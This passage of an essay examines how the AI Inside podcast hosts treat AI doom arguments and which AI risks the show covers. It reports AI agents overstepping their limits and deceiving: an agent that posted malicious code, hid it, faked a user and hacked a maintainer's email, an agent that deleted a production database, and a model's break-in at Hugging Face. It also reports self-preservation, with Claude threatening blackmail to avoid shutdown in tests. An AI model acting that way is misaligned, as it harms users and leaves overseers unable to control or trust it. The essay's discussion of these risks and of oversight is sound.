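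The belief may also have come before the money. Yudkowsky was warning about superhuman AI for years before Open Philanthropy existed, and donors who fear AI fund people who share their fear, just as cancer charities fund people who think cancer is a serious problem.

Geoffrey Hinton's warnings are much harder to attribute to ideology or money. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported for Forbes Australia on the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November. Hinton told the audience that he and his peers had always assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed, and that we don't know how to keep it under control. This is an awkward admission about his life's work, and he left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. He isn't known as a longtermist or a transhumanist, and his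 argument depends on neither view. The AI Safety Foundation helped found the lectures, but its support can hardly explain a worry he was already voicing in 2023.

Weiss-Blatt's appeal to credentials doesn't work against Hinton either. In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) complains that a documentary put the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li next to Yudkowsky, "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic". If credentials decide who deserves a hearing, Hinton qualifies, with a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize.

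He could still be wrong. Hinton compared supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", but engineers, unlike the child, have some influence over what the other party wants. Hinton answers that this influence is shallow, because training on people's ratings teaches a model to produce answers that people like, which isn't the same as giving it the goals the engineers intended. Researchers can test that claim without knowing anything about Hinton's finances.

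Paul Christiano, who gave the lectures, is easier to criticize on these grounds. He has long-standing ties to effective altruism, and *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he has just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he also said of AI labs' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now". These statements are hard to read as marketing for OpenAI.

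Christiano also described an incident this year in a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to Field, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to complete a challenge. When the project's maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done, created a fake user to vouch for the code and hacked the maintainer's email. The incident happened regardless of Christiano's beliefs about the far future, though it doesn't establish by itself that a takeover is likely.

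### Is doom a distraction?

Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously but object to making AGI the sole focus. They argue that describing superintelligence as inevitable turns the political choice of what kind of AI to build into the technical problem of how to align it. They also object to treating survey answers like those above as measured frequencies, since nobody has observed many civilisations building AGI and counted how many survived. And they think longtermists neglect slower routes to disaster, such as human rights abuses that weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against a common threat.

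They are less convincing when they say that longtermists conveniently choose risks that don't threaten companies' business models. Yudkowsky wants governments to shut down frontier AI research, which would threaten those business models a great deal.

Jarvis makes a similar complaint when he calls doom a distraction. AI researchers seem able to worry about several things at once. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. But senators and newspaper editors have less time, and any time they spend on extinction leaves less for problems such as a welfare office using a faulty algorithm.

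## How does Jason Howell respond, and which risks does the show take seriously?

Howell has said far less about doom on record than Jarvis has. His clearest question on the subject came in April 2025, when he asked LeCun whether AGI might be a distant theory that never comes true. LeCun could easily have said yes but didn't. Interviewers often ask what they think listeners want to know, so the question doesn't establish that Howell himself doubted AGI.

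### Howell's side of the conversation

*The TESCREAL FAQ* (Howell and Jarvis, 2024) lists the topics discussed with Torres but not who asked what. The notes for Weiss-Blatt's interview on AI Inside end on the need to take concerns about AI seriously and explore the technology responsibly. That sounds like a host being conciliatory after a critical interview, but the notes don't name the speaker, and Weiss-Blatt could just as easily have said it.

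According to a summary of the December 2025 episode with Ben Goertzel, Howell opened by pointing listeners to the discussion of jobs that AI might replace and how society could adapt. In the interview with Saleema Amershi two months later, one of the hosts asked whether companies were setting themselves up for failure by moving too fast, but the notes don't say which host.

In the notes, Jarvis usually appears as the writer of an essay on the week's topic, and Howell as the person who has tried something. Howell demonstrated Google's Genie world models live in May 2026 and reviewed a gadget called the Pebble Index in August. Howell and Jarvis list Alfred Nutile, who builds AI automations for clients, as the guest on an episode Howell presented without Jarvis in January. Howell seems most interested in what AI can do for the people who use it, and he could have that interest whether he thinks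 doom is nonsense or likely.

### Who gets invited

At least three guests, Weiss-Blatt, Torres and LeCun, have had a lot to say about doom. All three criticised the doomers, though Torres also expects advanced technology to cause a catastrophe. Howell and Jarvis advertise other guests too, most of whom build or sell AI, such as Tulsee Doshi, who runs the Gemini models at Google DeepMind, and Nick Fox, a senior vice president at Google. None of these other guests is known for arguing that AI doom is likely. A guest who does argue this may have appeared in one of the show's many other episodes, but the hosts don't name one in their description of the show.

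The news segment does cover people who worry about extinction. In April 2024, AI Inside covered Paul Christiano's appointment to the US AI Safety Institute and the closure of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where philosophers had developed much of the case for taking AI risk seriously. That week's guest was a magazine editor who had a new gadget, the Rabbit R1.

Goertzel is the most interesting choice because he shares several of the doomers' premises. He told Howell and Jarvis that human-level AGI could arrive around 2029 and that superhuman AI might follow quickly. He also brought up the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which a truly intelligent machine could keep improving itself. Like LeCun, he doesn't think language models can become AGI by themselves. So a person can accept Jarvis's point about the limits of language models and still expect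 AGI within a few years by another route.

Goertzel also had an answer to the preference for specialised AI that Jarvis shares with LeCun. Even if a thousand narrow systems did the world's work, somebody would have to build another when a new task came along. Goertzel replied that an AGI could build it, including for tasks that no human inventor would have thought of. That is a good commercial reason to want AGI, and a reason to expect companies to keep trying to build it, however muddled the term may be.

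The hosts divided the interview into chapters on definitions, timelines, investment, open source and careers, none of which is about whether superintelligence might kill people. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, the podcaster Shapira did ask Goertzel why he is so optimistic that superintelligence will be good for humanity. The closest the *AI Inside* hosts came was discussing the period between early AGI and superintelligence, when automation could leave people in developing countries without work or basic necessities. This is a serious worry, but it assumes that humanity survives the transition.

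Goertzel wants AGI to be open and decentralised, perhaps running partly on personal devices, so that a few corporations can't control it. Jarvis has similar worries about large firms, but a system spread over thousands of people's devices would be among the hardest to unplug.

Because of this choice of guests, regular listeners learn much more about the objections to doom than about the argument for it, which they mostly hear from people who reject it. The choice is weak evidence of what Howell believes, since producers book whoever is available and interesting, and a company with a product to launch is usually available. AI companies also help pay for the show. Your360 AI, which sells career coaching by voice AI, sponsored the Goertzel episode. Such sponsorship deserves the same scrutiny as the funding of AI doom, though it proves no more about the show than that funding did about the doomers.

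### The risks that get airtime

Jarvis complains that talk of doom takes attention away from present harms, but on his own show present harms get most of the attention. The chapter times that Howell and Jarvis publish give a rough idea of how much, although advertisements can shift the times and the hosts may go off topic. All the examples here are from spring 2026.

| Risk | Example | Episode | Minutes, roughly |
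|---|---|---|---|
| Agent failure | A coding agent deletes a company's database | 29 April | 8 |
| Security | Criminals use a software flaw that AI helped them exploit | 13 May | 3 |
| Security | First results of Project Glasswing | 28 May | 8 |
| Military use | Google's classified deal with the Pentagon | 29 April | 6 |
| False information | Errors in Google's AI Overviews | 8 April | 5 |
| Loss of human skill | A neuroscientist's essay on AI and human intelligence | 29 April | 9 |
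| Concentrated power | Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI | 28 May | 23 |

The coding agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude. It wiped the company's production database and backups in nine seconds, then "confessed to knowing exactly what it shouldn't have done". The deletion is better evidence than the confession, because a language model can produce a fluent explanation of a mistake whether or not the explanation is true. But the speed of the deletion is a problem for Jarvis's belief that people can just unplug a machine, because nobody could do that in nine seconds. The company would have done better to limit what the agent could delete and to keep a backup it couldn't access.

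Howell and Jarvis had covered a similar accident in February, when an agent called OpenClaw deleted a Meta executive's emails. The same month, Amershi described a failure that is harder to notice. Her team at Microsoft built a simulated market, the Magentic Marketplace, in which AI agents buy from and sell to one another. The leading models tended to accept the first proposal they received, regardless of its quality. Someone who shops through such an agent may never learn of a better offer.

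Howell and Jarvis have also played down a story about Moltbook, a social network on which 1.5 million AI agents were supposedly joking and organising among themselves. In the notes for 4 February, they point out that people were behind almost all of the agents. This matters because independent machines organising in public would have been much more alarming than people using bots to post.

The May item on security was about an attack described in the notes as the first criminal zero-day built with AI. A zero-day exploits a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. Google said that criminals had planned to use this one in a mass hacking spree. Well-meant uses of AI can also overwhelm defenders. A week later the hosts covered a complaint from Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, that AI-powered bug hunters had made the project's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable".

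Military use of AI came up repeatedly on the show in the spring. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over military AI, and OpenAI rushed to replace it. Howell and Jarvis titled their episode "OpenAI's Opportunistic and Sloppy Deal", one of the few titles in which they give an opinion. In April, Google signed its own classified agreement the day after 600 employees urged it not to.

On false information, the hosts paired two headlines about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results. According to one, the summaries are correct nine times out of ten, and according to the other, they tell millions of lies an hour. Both can be true, because a service that answers ten million questions an hour and gets a tenth of them wrong produces a million wrong answers an hour.

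A case from 7 May is harder to reconcile with Jarvis's view that responsibility generally lies with the user. A Canadian fiddler sued Google because an AI Overview had wrongly called him a sex offender. The fiddler hadn't used the tool, and someone who looked him up would only have typed his name. Jarvis has already allowed that Google might share the blame when it puts a chatbot next to its search engine, and the case for blaming Google seems stronger here. In June he and Howell covered a German ruling that AI Overviews are Google's own words and that Google is liable when they are false.

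The neuroscientist's essay argues that AI is cannibalising human intelligence. It is labelled an "Excellent essay" in the chapter list for 29 April, and the show gave it slightly more time than the deleted database. Its concern is closer to the old fears about television than to the fear of extinction. It is unclear which host wrote the label. Praise from Jarvis would be surprising, because he counts the worry that technology will make us stupid among the moral panics.

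*Magnifica Humanitas*, the Pope's 42,300-word encyclical, got by far the most time, taking up nearly a third of the 28 May episode, which Howell and Jarvis titled "Pope Leo Challenges Silicon Valley's AI Vision". One chapter, "Jeff's good bits", links to Jarvis's own essay on the encyclical. Jarvis presumably approved of those parts, but he may not have agreed with the Pope about everything. The hosts then discussed a more ordinary example of technology companies' power, the lobbying that had stopped President Trump from signing an order on AI.

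Job loss may be the closest the show comes to a doom story of its own. In February, Howell and Jarvis spent almost 19 minutes on entrepreneur Matt Shumer's warning that AI agents would affect nearly every job within a few years. Two weeks later, they spent about 17 minutes on "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a viral memo about economic collapse, and the fall in share prices that accompanied it. In March, they paired a headline about the "dreaded AI jobs wipeout" with one arguing that technology has never caused a job apocalypse.

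### Blackmail learned from fiction

Some of the news covered on the show has been much more relevant to the doomers' argument. On 13 May the hosts spent a little over three minutes on Anthropic's explanation of why Claude had threatened people with blackmail. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude handled an invented company's email and read that an executive was having an affair and was going to shut Claude down. Claude usually threatened to reveal the affair, and models from other companies often did the same.

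In Howell and Jarvis's summary, Anthropic says Claude learned to behave like a villainous machine from decades of science fiction about them. Jarvis could use this to argue that, if the model was imitating a character, the threat is no evidence that it really wanted to survive, and that people who publish frightening stories about AI may be making it slightly more dangerous.

But blackmail does the same damage whether it comes from a drive to survive or from imitating thrillers. Anthropic didn't intend Claude to blackmail anyone, and training produced the behaviour anyway, which is how the argument for doom begins. The test doesn't complete that argument, because the company in the test was fictional, the testers had left Claude few other ways to avoid being shut down, and they were watching.

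The explanation also suggests a remedy, which is to train the model on better examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, reports that stories about AIs behaving well helped in experiments on older Claude models. Training on cases like those in a test was less useful, because it improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. So developers can change this sort of behaviour, but a better test score may not mean it has changed elsewhere.

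### Does withholding a model matter?

The show first covered Claude Mythos on 1 April 2026, after a data leak revealed that Anthropic was testing a secret model. A week later Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos to the general public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Howell and Jarvis discussed the announcement for over 17 minutes in an episode titled "Does Witholding Claude Mythos Even Matter?"

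One reason to say no is that the danger might be mostly advertising, as Jarvis suspects of such warnings in general. The results of Anthropic's Glasswing project, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos so that they could repair important software, weaken that explanation. The model found thousands of critical flaws, so the ability was real even if the announcement was also good publicity.

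Withholding a model doesn't last, which is a better reason to doubt that it matters. In early June Anthropic gave Mythos to another 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The following week it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to anyone willing to pay twice the price of its Opus model. Howell and Jarvis titled their episode on the release "Anthropic's Fable 5 Is Mythos for Plebes". Anthropic had gone from withholding Mythos to selling Fable 5 in about nine weeks.

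Nine weeks helps defenders who can repair their software in that time, but many can't. In November 2026, five months after the release of Fable 5, *Infosecurity Magazine* reported the security firm VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. Maintainers had fixed 217, and Anthropic had reported 4,866 more to them. The delay also depended on Anthropic choosing to wait, and a competitor with an equally capable model might not.

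### From the escape to the training pause

By late July the hosts were covering the control of AI almost every week. They spent ten minutes on GPT-5.6 Sol's break-in at Hugging Face, then returned to the subject on 30 July, when more than 1,100 AI workers asked the US government to help pace AI development. Over a thousand of those workers were at OpenAI and Anthropic. The hosts also linked to a response from Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who usually opposes new rules on technology.

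In the same episode, Howell and Jarvis spent over ten minutes on a bill to require a kill switch for AI. They noted that a loophole would have exempted the incident that inspired the bill. A doomer could make this objection too, since it implies that the bill was too weak. The article they linked went further and argued that a kill switch "solves for the wrong problem". Whichever objection is right, a kill switch is difficult to write into law.

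An unreleased OpenAI model, Astra, had solved ten open mathematics problems for about $2,000 of computing, only 16 months after LeCun told the hosts how badly models did on new olympiad questions. On 4 August they discussed whether this brought AGI closer and cited the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called the inference from mathematics to AGI a "fallacy of composition", the mistake of assuming that what is true of a part must be true of the whole. Marcus is right that a brilliant mathematician need not be good at anything else.

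Marcus is a regular source for the show. The notes for seven episodes from late April to early June and five from late July to 19 August cite him three times and never mention Yudkowsky, Hinton or Bengio. He criticizes AI hype and wants stricter regulation, so he is hardly an industry advocate. Still, the hosts seem readier to turn to him for doubts about AI's abilities than to a doomer for warnings about its dangers.

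Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI had paused training and added security measures after the Hugging Face break-in. Howell and Jarvis made this the title story of their 19 August episode and discussed it for about eight minutes. They then spent twelve minutes on whether software can reliably mark or detect AI-written text, a subject on which Jarvis had just published an essay.

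In the notes, they quote Sam Altman admitting that OpenAI's models show "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that the models don't always pursue what their developers want. When Altman signed the statement on extinction in 2023, Jarvis could attribute it to ego and marketing. The pause in training is harder to explain that way because, according to the same notes, OpenAI's losses were growing while Anthropic had just made its first profit, so pausing for the sake of image would have been expensive.
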